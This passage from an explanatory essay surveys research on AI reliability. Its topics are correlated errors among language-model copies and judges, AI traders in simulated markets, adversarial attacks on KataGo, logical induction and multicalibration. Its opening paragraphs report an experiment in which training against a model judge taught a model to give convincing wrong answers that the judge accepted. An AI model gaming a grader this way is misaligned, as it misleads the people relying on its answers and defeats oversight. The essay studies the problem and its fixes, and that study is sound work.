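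In the main experiment, two rounds of training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct barely changed, from 21% to 20%. The judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers before training and about 91% afterwards. The model had learned to make mistakes that looked convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so the faulty reward caused the problem, not the training method.

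The experiment exaggerates the problem for a capable model. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately prevented the models from reasoning at length, which kept their accuracy low and allowed a large gap. With longer reasoning, about 84% of one model's answers were correct before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs.

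Replacing the judge did not solve the problem. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. Even when judges from three families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison helped much more. It then accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to work out the problem independently before judging the answer in front of it. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself but had been relying on the answer it was shown. A version of this check in which the judge never saw the proposed answer also prevented the inflation when Zhou used it as the training reward.

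A judge can only provide this check if it can solve the problem. On programming tasks, having the judge write its own answer first helped the larger models but made the smallest one's verdicts less reliable, because most of its solutions were wrong. The accuracy of the model being trained also stayed roughly the same under the better reward. Writing an answer first therefore lets a model use the information it has learned, but does not correct that information where it is wrong.

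KataGo's training had a milder fault. Each game ended with a correct result, but the games seldom reached the positions KataGo misjudged. In Zhou's experiment the results themselves were wrong, as they would be for a system that learned house prices from surveyors' inflated valuations. More games with more varied opponents can help reach the missing positions, but they make the problem of wrong results worse if every opponent is trained to satisfy the same mistaken judge.

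### Could a system learn from its first loss?

A defender of single systems can object that KataGo is a poor test, because it was trained only on Go and wasn't updated while the adversary practised against it. In a market, by contrast, every profitable trade against a wrong price moves the price. A general AI that learned continuously might lose to a new strategy once, work out why, and never lose to it again.

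The objection is right about how frozen systems differ from markets, and Wang and colleagues point out that developers commonly deploy systems in a fixed state. The repairs also give it some support. Defending KataGo against one adversary took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. If KataGo had been learning throughout, an adversary would have had to keep finding new variants, and each would have worked for a shorter time. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an adversary is still learning to beat it, but did not test any.

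The number of losses a system needs to remove a weakness depends on how much it learns from each one. If a weakness has 1,000 variants, a system that corrects only the variant it has just met can lose 1,000 times, while one that learns the general rule from its first loss loses only once. The repaired versions of KataGo were closer to the first case. The original weakness became known in 2022, and attacks using new variants of it still won most of their games against the May 2024 version.

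A market also corrects prices one at a time. A trader who bids down one overpriced share does nothing about the next, but the next one gives another trader a reason to look. A learning system likewise needs opponents who keep searching for flaws after each repair. If they come from outside, the system uses competition well but does not replace it. If the developers supply them, the developers must also provide the resources for the search, and in KataGo's case the search took far more resources than the repairs.

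Go is a narrow domain with fixed rules, a limited set of legal moves and an unmistakable result, and Tseng and colleagues chose it because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most other fields. A general system faces many more situations in which an opponent could look for mistakes, but it can also learn from explanations. A novice Go player can learn the rule about ring-shaped groups from a single sentence, whereas KataGo can learn it only from examples. A language model that reliably applied such an explanation might stop every variant of the attack at once.

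Experience with general systems is still limited. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained an attacking model against a varied population of defending models that were learning at the same time. OpenAI used the results to make its products harder to manipulate, but the paper still describes robustness as "far from solved".

Learning from a loss also requires noticing it. KataGo's losses were obvious as soon as a game ended. An AI that forecasts house prices gets its results much later, and anyone profiting from its error in the meantime has no reason to report it.

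## Do copies of one model, or several models, count as many traders?

A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model or combine models from several companies. Such a group could replace the crowd of outside traders that a market relies on if its members' errors were largely independent. Several research teams have measured how independent those errors are.

### Ten copies in a prediction market

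In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, trade with each other. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer. An automated market maker quoted a price for each answer and raised it as the copies bought. In each of three rounds, every copy saw the current prices, chose an answer, stated its confidence, and bought shares if its confidence exceeded the price. The copies started with $100 each and kept their gains and losses over 50 questions.

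The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70. Under the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the ten copies therefore counted as about 1.4 independent ones. All ten were right together or wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. The margins of error overlap, so trading may have done no harm, but it did not visibly help. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, with no upward trend. Selection could not favor better traders either, because only luck can make one of several identical copies richer than the rest.

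Begin and colleagues then tried to make the traders differ. They gave each copy a role, such as sceptic or subject expert, or varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They also measured the correlation between models from four families.

| Traders | Error correlation | Effective number, out of ten | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
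| Copies with different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Copies with different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | not reported |

Roles lowered the correlation without an obvious loss of accuracy. The apparent gain in accuracy could be chance, because the figures have margins of error of 3 to 6 points. Even ten traders with the correlation found between different model families would count as only about two independent traders.

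Part of the correlation comes from preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. In the largest model tested, a version of Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%.

But a higher correlation does not always mean more shared mistakes. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Its copies' errors have a correlation of 0.36. If training makes the model always give its more common answer to each question, the correlation rises to 1, yet a majority vote among many copies would give the same answers as before. Preference training may partly have this effect, making a single answer more like the result of a vote. Voting then helps less because there is less random error to remove.

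### What thirty guesses have in common

Numerical estimates show more clearly what copies share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 openly available models 529 Fermi problems, which are questions that people can only answer by estimating from rough assumptions. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers divided each error into the model's average error on that question and how far that answer was from the model's average answer.

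The second part was practically uncorrelated between copies, so copies do behave like independent forecasters, but their answers scatter around the model's usual answer rather than the truth. The first part made up about 91% of the variance. For a typical model, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

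Letting the copies talk to each other did not change this. Over three rounds of debate, in which they saw each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, while the average errors stayed almost the same. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much. When thirty agents converge on one number, their agreement is little more informative than the first answer was, though an outsider might take it for strong evidence.

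Copies are much more useful when a single success is enough. Suppose a model finds the flaw in a mathematical proof in 5% of its attempts, and anyone can confirm the flaw once somebody has pointed it out. A hundred independent attempts will find it more than 99% of the time. Copies can also divide up a search, as specialists in a market do. But if the model lacks the idea needed to see the flaw, every copy will miss it.

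### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

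Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This could mean that models from different developers are coming to share the same weaknesses. It could also reflect mistakes in the answer key, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

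Panels of models that grade other models' work have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only two independent votes. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and no way of weighting the votes made up for the loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which still makes them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

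Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast real-world events. The models saw each question's title and background. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the events may have appeared in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 without the most suspicious questions.

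All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. They were therefore inefficient relative to anyone who had noticed this.

### Shared mistakes or shared luck?

Part of the correlation Spiro measured comes from chance in the outcomes rather than flaws in the models. Suppose two forecasters predict the probability of heads for many tosses of a fair coin. Both say about 50% each time, with independent random deviations of about 5 points. Both are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. The toss contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the random deviation contributes only 0.0025. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.2525, or 0.99, even though nobody could predict the direction of either forecaster's next error.

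Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for this. The average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. Suppose the crowd's forecasts were as good as anyone's could be, so that all of its error was luck. Once their average bias is subtracted, the models' errors have a variance of about 0.16, of which any two models share about 0.125. Subtracting the 0.084 due to luck from both numbers leaves a variance of about 0.08, of which about 0.04 is shared. The correlation between the models' avoidable errors is then about 0.5, and the three models count as about 1.5 independent forecasters. If the crowd missed things it could have known, luck accounts for less of the error and the corrected correlation is higher.

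Difficulty has a similar effect, since two students who both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will have correlated marks even if they learned nothing from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each question, then looked for agreement that these did not explain. On Helm, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some correlation remained among models with the same contributors or a common development history.

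But the analysis has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same myth, a question about it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies, whose answers showed which questions were hard only for OpenAI's. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent answers to questions of varying kinds. So it is impossible to determine from the answers alone how much of the agreement is a shared flaw.

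The more useful test of efficiency is whether an observer can predict the direction of the error. Every model may misjudge next year's rainfall because nobody knows it, and every model may repeat the same medical myth. Averaging the models' answers removes neither of these shared errors, but only the myth lets a doctor predict which way the models will be wrong.

Fortuna and Bertalanič's results illustrate the difference. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even an ideal estimator would show this pattern, because someone who is unsure how large a quantity is should guess somewhere in the middle. An observer could use the pattern directly only if he already knew whether the true answer was large or small. He could, however, use the models' average error, which was positive for every model, clearly so for ten of them. A simple correction learned from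 questions with known answers removed it. This gave the observer an advantage without making him an expert on the questions, since the correction did not reduce the variation in the models' errors from one question to another.

### When a mixed team beats the best model

Most of these measurements come from models that were small or already old by 2026. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions, after a search step had gathered information available at the time of each forecast. They explain the benefit of averaging with an identity. For forecasts pᵢ with average p̄ and an outcome y,

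(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

If two models give an event 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 70%, so using that average reduces the squared error by 0.1², or 0.01, to 0.09. This reduction depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcome, so shared luck cannot distort it as it distorts the correlation between the models' errors.

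Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a smaller model the team had trained for forecasting differed more from the others. The team tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models with at most three forecasts from each. The best combination used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

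The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team chose the best combination using the same questions it used to measure the scores. It also reported no margins of error. Mixing different models helps only if the weaker ones are good enough. In the Fermi experiments, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

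### Do more AI traders make a market more efficient?

Traders can also respond to each other's trades. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated this with programs that learned to trade by trial and error in markets modelled on ten US shares. They measured efficiency as the share of the variation in returns that public information could not predict. Without AI traders, it was about 87%. One AI trader with 10% of the wealth raised it to about 89%, and five AI traders splitting that 10% raised it to about 92%. Five ideal traders who fully understood the market would have raised it to about 95%.

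More traders therefore helped in this case, but they also made it harder for each other to learn. A program learns by placing experimental orders and measuring what they earn. These orders move prices, so the other programs get misleading results. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one program alongside four ideal traders and another alongside four programs that were still experimenting. Both then traded against the same opponents, and the first earned returns 2.8% higher. Even against opponents that had stopped experimenting, the programs struggled to find the best response. This difficulty reduced returns by about 2.9 percentage points, while the disturbance from other learners reduced them by about 1 point.

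A market can also combine information that no single trader has in full. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three language models different pieces of information and let them trade in turn. In the hardest version, three statements, A, B and C, were each equally likely to be true or false, and a contract paid £1 if exactly two were true. The first trader knew whether B and C were true, the second knew about A and C, and the third knew about A and B. All three statements were true, so the contract was worthless.

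The first trader sees two true facts but can't tell whether A is true, so he prices the contract at 50p. The second also sees two true facts and leaves the price there. The third can now work out the answer. If C were false, the second trader would have known from the 50p price that B was true, because the first trader would have cut the price to zero if B and C were both false. Knowing that A was also true, the second trader would then have raised the price to £1. He left it at 50p, so C must be true and the contract is worthless.

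The AI traders rarely managed this. In the median market, the price gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.50 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where they mostly replaced confident mistakes with prices near 50p. A single model that knew all three facts would only have had to count them, so trading makes the task needlessly harder when a developer can put all the information in one place.

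Traders may also have no incentive to correct a price. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which six language models forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset paid 3 guilders a period on average and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 60. The experiment set the price by adding 3 to the average forecast for the next period and dividing the sum by 1.05. If five models forecast 300 and the sixth forecasts 60, the average is 260 and the price is about 250. The experiment rewarded accurate predictions of the price, so a model that kept forecasting 60 would earn nothing while the others pushed the price up.

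Some advanced models kept the price near 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves, but in mixed markets they began to follow trends when the other models did. Runs with the same set-up sometimes stayed stable and sometimes produced bubbles, even when only a minority of the models formed bubbles on their own. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by adapting to the others, but made the price more volatile. Although the models differed, the rewards encouraged them to join in an error that some would have avoided alone.

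### Making the differences count

Running more copies of a model adds search effort and reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce any bias that all the copies share. To reduce that bias, a developer has to change one of its causes, not just add randomness. At a very high temperature, Begin's team reduced the correlation between copies to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%.

Training models on different data can remove errors caused by what the original data left out. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by a learner's random choices, which more runs on the same data can reduce, from errors caused by the data itself. Suppose one house in 10,000 stands on unstable ground, and a developer trains ten models on the same 10,000 sales. The sales have a 37% chance of including no such house, and then none of the models can learn from them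 how unstable ground affects the price. If the developer instead uses five independent sets of 10,000 sales, the chance that all five lack such a house is below 1%. The models that have seen one can then disagree with the rest, but a simple majority vote could overrule them, so the developer still needs a way to recognise that they are right.

Different training methods can help even when the data is the same, as the specially trained forecaster in Aitchison's team suggests. Repeating the same training from another random starting point helps less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their starting point, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

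Even copies of one model can have different information. If one copy reads a company's accounts and another reads its customers' complaints, each may notice something the other could not know. This helps only if somebody combines what they found. Both copies will still misread a document in the same way if the model has learned to misread it.

Incentives determine whether a model with a different forecast has reason to report it. A developer could imitate a trader's incentive to look for others' mistakes by rewarding each model for how much it improves the team's forecast. Aitchison and colleagues identified Grok's value in roughly this way. A model that only repeated the others would then receive little reward, however accurate it was. As in self-play, this works only if the models do not judge the outcomes themselves.

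## Can one algorithm run a market of traders inside itself?

Rewarding each model for improving a shared forecast imitates a market with a handful of traders. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), takes this idea much further by describing an algorithm that runs a market among trading programs and uses the market's prices as its own probabilities. Every program that runs fast enough eventually joins, and the team proved that none of them can exploit the prices without limit. The team, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, included Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares.

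### Betting on mathematics

Even an AI that knows everything an observer knows may not have time to work out what follows from it. Someone who knows the definition of π has enough information to compute its 87,653rd digit, but may not know what that digit is. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

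Garrabrant's team instead treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, the algorithm sets a price for every statement, and trading programs buy or sell shares at those prices. A separate program, the deductive process, proves theorems and adds them to a growing list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

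Each trading program must produce its orders for day n in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An order is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. This number must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A program's performance is judged by what its shares would be worth in each case that the proven theorems leave open. Suppose it buys ten shares in statement A at 20 cents each and ten in statement B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case, even if nobody ever proves which one is true.

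A program exploits the prices if its possible losses never exceed a fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and the proof appeared on day 10. A program that bought one share a day would never have more than $5 at risk and would gain 50 cents a day after day 10. Prices that no polynomial-time program can exploit form a logical inductor.

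An older standard, which Bruno de Finetti used in 1937 to justify the laws of probability, forbids any set of bets on which a reasoner is certain to lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that this demands too much. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such bets, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. A logical inductor can lose to better-informed traders, but no polynomial-time program can keep winning against it forever.

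### A price that never settles

Suppose the price of a share in some statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A program can profit by buying low and selling high, but it has to limit its risk, so it never holds more than one share. If it traded 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it would profit every time, but the sum at risk would grow without limit.

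Its orders must also be continuous, so it trades gradually. It starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents, and by 40 cents it buys whatever it still needs to own a whole share. It starts selling above 55 cents, and by 60 cents it sells everything it has. It doesn't trade between 45 and 55 cents.

Let H be the fraction of a share it holds, and V the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far. Every purchase costs at least 5 cents a share less than 50 cents, and every sale brings in at least 5 cents a share more. Its cash is therefore at least

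0.05·V − 0.50·H.

Since H is never more than 1, the program can never be more than 50 cents down, even if the statement turns out to be false. Each full swing of the price adds at least 2 to V, which raises this lower limit by at least 10 cents. After 1,000 swings, the program is up at least $99.50. If the swings never stop, the program exploits the prices, so they cannot come from a logical inductor. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore eventually settle.

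This program makes money without predicting whether the statement is true. Another could buy both a statement and its negation whenever they cost less than $1 together. In a Bayesian average over a fixed pool of hypotheses, each hypothesis has to predict the outcomes itself. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a key difference from their market, where a program can contribute a single piece of knowledge, such as that two prices are inconsistent.

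### How the algorithm finds its prices

Protecting the prices against one known program is fairly easy. The algorithm has to protect them against infinitely many, most of which it has not yet run. On day n it takes four steps:

1. It admits one more program. A fixed list pairs every possible program with every polynomial time limit, and the algorithm uses the first n entries. A program that exceeds its limit places no orders.
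2. It limits their budgets. For every whole number b, it makes a version of each program that can't lose more than $b in any case the theorems leave open. It shrinks orders that could break the budget, and stops a program's trading once it might have lost everything.
3. It pools the orders. The version of program k with a budget of $b has a weight of 2^−(k+b), so programs near the top of the list count most.
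4. It sets prices at which the pool can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Such prices always exist. Suppose the pool contains two programs that trade a single statement. At price p, one orders 2 × (0.7 − p) shares and the other orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at 60 cents. At that price the first program buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the pool gains nothing. If the statement is true, 8 cents pass from the second program to the first. The budgets select among programs as a market selects among traders, because a program that keeps losing eventually uses up its budget, while one that wins can risk more.

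If the pool still wanted to buy at $1, the algorithm would set the price at $1, where no buyer can profit. With many statements, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. One rule for adjusting prices adds to each price the number of shares the pool orders, then limits the result to between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only statements that cost $1 and sells only statements that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep any gain within the allowance of 2^−n dollars.

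Without continuous orders, there might be no prices that balance the programs' orders. An example is the statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 50 cents". If programs could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, the prices of a series of such statements approach 50 cents so closely that no program can tell which side they will fall on.

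The pool's gains over all days add up to less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. Its possible losses are limited too, because the sum of b·2^−(k+b) over all programs and budgets is $2. Now suppose that program k, with a budget of $b, has gained G since it joined. Even if all the others have lost everything they could, the pool has gained at least 2^−(k+b)·G − 2. This must be less than 1, so

G < 3·2^(k+b).

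If a program's possible losses are limited, some budget is large enough that it never restricts the program. The program's gains are then also limited, so it does not exploit the prices.

The protection can be weak. By the same formula, a program with a budget of $5 can gain at most $98,304 if it is tenth on the list, and at most about 10³² dollars if it is hundredth.

This market also avoids two problems that real traders create. Kyle's insider leaves half the error in the price because nobody else knows about it. Here the list of traders includes every polynomial-time program, so if one leaves an error in the price, others with the same information trade on it. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that traders stop doing research when prices leave them nothing to earn. The algorithm runs its programs whether or not they earn anything, and its operator pays for the computing time.

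### What the theorems guarantee

When a program can quickly write down a series of true statements that are increasingly hard to prove, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will not appear until much later. If prices kept falling short of $1, a trading program could buy the statements cheaply and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven results after checking enough of them. Where no fast program can find a pattern, prices approach the overall frequency of true statements. If the late digits of π are as unpredictable as they look, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

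The theorem closest to Fama's condition concerns bias. Let Pᵢ be the price of statement i on day i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An observer gives each statement a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, using any polynomial-time rule that depends continuously on the prices. The bias he measures after n statements is

Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

If the deductive process eventually settles every statement and the total weight grows without limit, Bₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, so if it converges, it converges to zero. Calibration follows by giving weight only to statements priced near, for example, 80 cents. If the share of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Calibration alone is much weaker than this theorem, because a forecaster who knows very little can achieve it. The theorem lets the observer look for bias in any set of statements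 that a fast program can pick out.

Because errors can be correlated, the theorem does not simply guarantee that the bias disappears. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a digit of π that nobody can predict determines whether all the statements in a block are true or all are false. The right price is 50 cents. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true, or 90%, and the prices look at least 40 points too low. If the next block is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true, and the prices look at least 40 points too high.

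The guarantee is stronger if feedback arrives in time. The bias converges to zero if a polynomial-time program can work out how the earlier statements in the observer's set turned out before the algorithm has to price the next one. Daily forecasts of house prices two years ahead don't meet this condition, because more than 700 new forecasts are due before the first result arrives.

Another theorem bears on the claim that an AI does not knowingly keep a bias. In the long run, a logical inductor's price for a statement equals the price it expects to set later. If it could predict that more computation would raise the price, it would already have raised it. A logical inductor therefore satisfies a version of the first premise of the two-premise proof. It satisfies the second premise only in the long run, and only for observers that are polynomial-time programs.

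### What the guarantee costs

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". To set prices, their algorithm tries one set of fractions after another, checking each set against every combination of true and false for the statements in that day's orders. A hundred statements have more than 10³⁰ combinations.

Nobody can calculate in advance how long the algorithm will take to learn something. Suppose a formula gave, for any provable statement and any level of confidence, a deadline after which the price must be above that level. A program could then determine whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against each deadline. If a proof exists, the search will find it. If none exists, the price settles somewhere below $1, so it will eventually miss a deadline. But logicians have proved that no program can do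 this for every statement, so no such formula can exist.

The price of an unprovable statement can't reach $1 because a program could sell shares in it at ever higher prices, one when the price passes 50 cents, another above 75 cents, a third above 87.5 cents, and so on. Its possible losses add up to at most $1, but if the statement might still be false, its possible gains have no limit.

The algorithm is protected only against strategies that a polynomial-time program can carry out. Garrabrant and colleagues note that admitting a smaller class of programs, such as those limited to a time proportional to n², would give a faster but less capable algorithm. The algorithm has to do more computing than the programs it guards against because it runs them all. An observer with more computing time, or with information that never enters the system, can find errors that the algorithm misses.

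The algorithm also can't choose which questions to work on, and a person who cares about only one conjecture can't direct its effort there. Traders in a real market, by contrast, look wherever they expect to profit. The algorithm doesn't make decisions either, so the theorems support epistemic efficiency but not instrumental efficiency.

Finally, an outside process has to settle the bets. For mathematics, a program does this by checking proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that traders could instead bet on the pixels of a webcam image, and the camera would settle those bets. But the algorithm accepts whatever results it receives. If a faulty proof checker listed a false statement as a theorem, the statement's price would rise to $1, and traders that had correctly bet against it would lose money.

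### Correcting one group at a time

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a method they developed to make predictions about people fairer, which gives a guarantee after a limited number of steps. Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants in a poor district each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the rest each have a 20% chance. An algorithm that predicts 27% for everyone in the district is perfectly calibrated there, but its prediction is 63 percentage points too low for every reliable applicant.

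Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large, specified collection, such as all the groups that four facts about an applicant can define. If some combination of those facts picks out the reliable applicants, the predictions for those applicants must also be right on average.

The groups must be identifiable before the results are known, because anyone can find a group with surprising results afterwards. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an algorithm that forecasts rain a year ahead. For each of ten days, it predicts an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the algorithm was far too pessimistic about her two sunny days. She is right, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance, so no observer could have predicted the direction of the error.

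To achieve multicalibration, an auditor searches the collection for a group with biased predictions. The developer corrects the predictions for that group, and the auditor, which can be a program, searches again. In a simpler version, the auditor checks only the average prediction in each group. Suppose the lender's applicants form four equally large categories by age and employment, and the auditor can check the self-employed, the employed, the under-30s and the over-30s. Every prediction starts at 50%.

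| Category | True chance of repaying | After correcting by employment | After also correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, under 30 | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Self-employed, over 30 | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Employed, under 30 | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| Employed, over 30 | 90% | 80% | 95% |

Of the self-employed, 60% repay, and of the employed, 80% do, so the first two corrections set the predictions for those groups to 60% and 80%. The auditor then finds that predictions for the under-30s are 15 points too high and those for the over-30s 15 points too low. After two more corrections, the predictions are unbiased for all four groups.

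Yet every prediction is wrong by 5 points. An observer who can use only age or only employment can't find these errors. An observer who combines the two can see that the predictions for young self-employed applicants are too high. The predictions are efficient relative to the first observer but not the second.

### Why the corrections must end

The groups overlap, so correcting one can create a bias in another. The process still has to end, because every correction reduces the same total error. Write xᵢ for the prediction for person i and pᵢ for the true probability, and let E be the average of (xᵢ − pᵢ)² over everybody. Suppose the predictions for a group are too high by d on average, where a negative d means too low. Subtracting d from each of them changes the group's average squared error by

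−2d·d + d² = −d².

If the group makes up a share g of the population, E falls by g·d². If a corrected prediction is below 0% or above 100%, moving it to the nearer limit brings it closer to the truth.

If every prediction starts at 50%, none is wrong by more than 50 points, so E is at most 0.25. If the auditor reports only biases of at least 5 points in groups that contain at least 10% of the population, each correction reduces E by at least 0.1 × 0.05², or 0.00025. Since E can't fall below zero, there can be at most 0.25/0.00025 = 1,000 corrections.

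This limit doesn't depend on how many groups the collection contains, so the developer would make at most 1,000 corrections even if the auditor checked a billion groups. The limit is higher for smaller groups, and rises to a million for groups that make up one person in 10,000. The argument also assumes that the developer knows each group's true bias. In practice he has to estimate it from results, and small groups provide few of them.

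Full multicalibration takes more computation, because the predictions must be right on average among the members of each group who received the same prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a program of size at most proportional to s/(α⁴g) can achieve this, where s is the size of a program that can recognise a group's members, α is the permitted bias and g is the smallest group's share of the population. If the permitted bias is 5 percentage points and the smallest group is 10% of the population, 1/(α⁴g) is 1.6 million.

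They also prove that the method can start from any existing predictor without increasing its average squared error. KataGo, by contrast, became weaker at ordinary Go after nine rounds of attack and defence.

Finding the biased groups can be much harder than correcting them. If a lender records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are about 660 billion ways to define a group by four of them. The basic algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of groups. A faster search would have to solve weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy results slightly better than chance whenever a given collection of rules contains a good enough one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as that problem, and for many kinds of rule, nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

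### What an auditor can inspect

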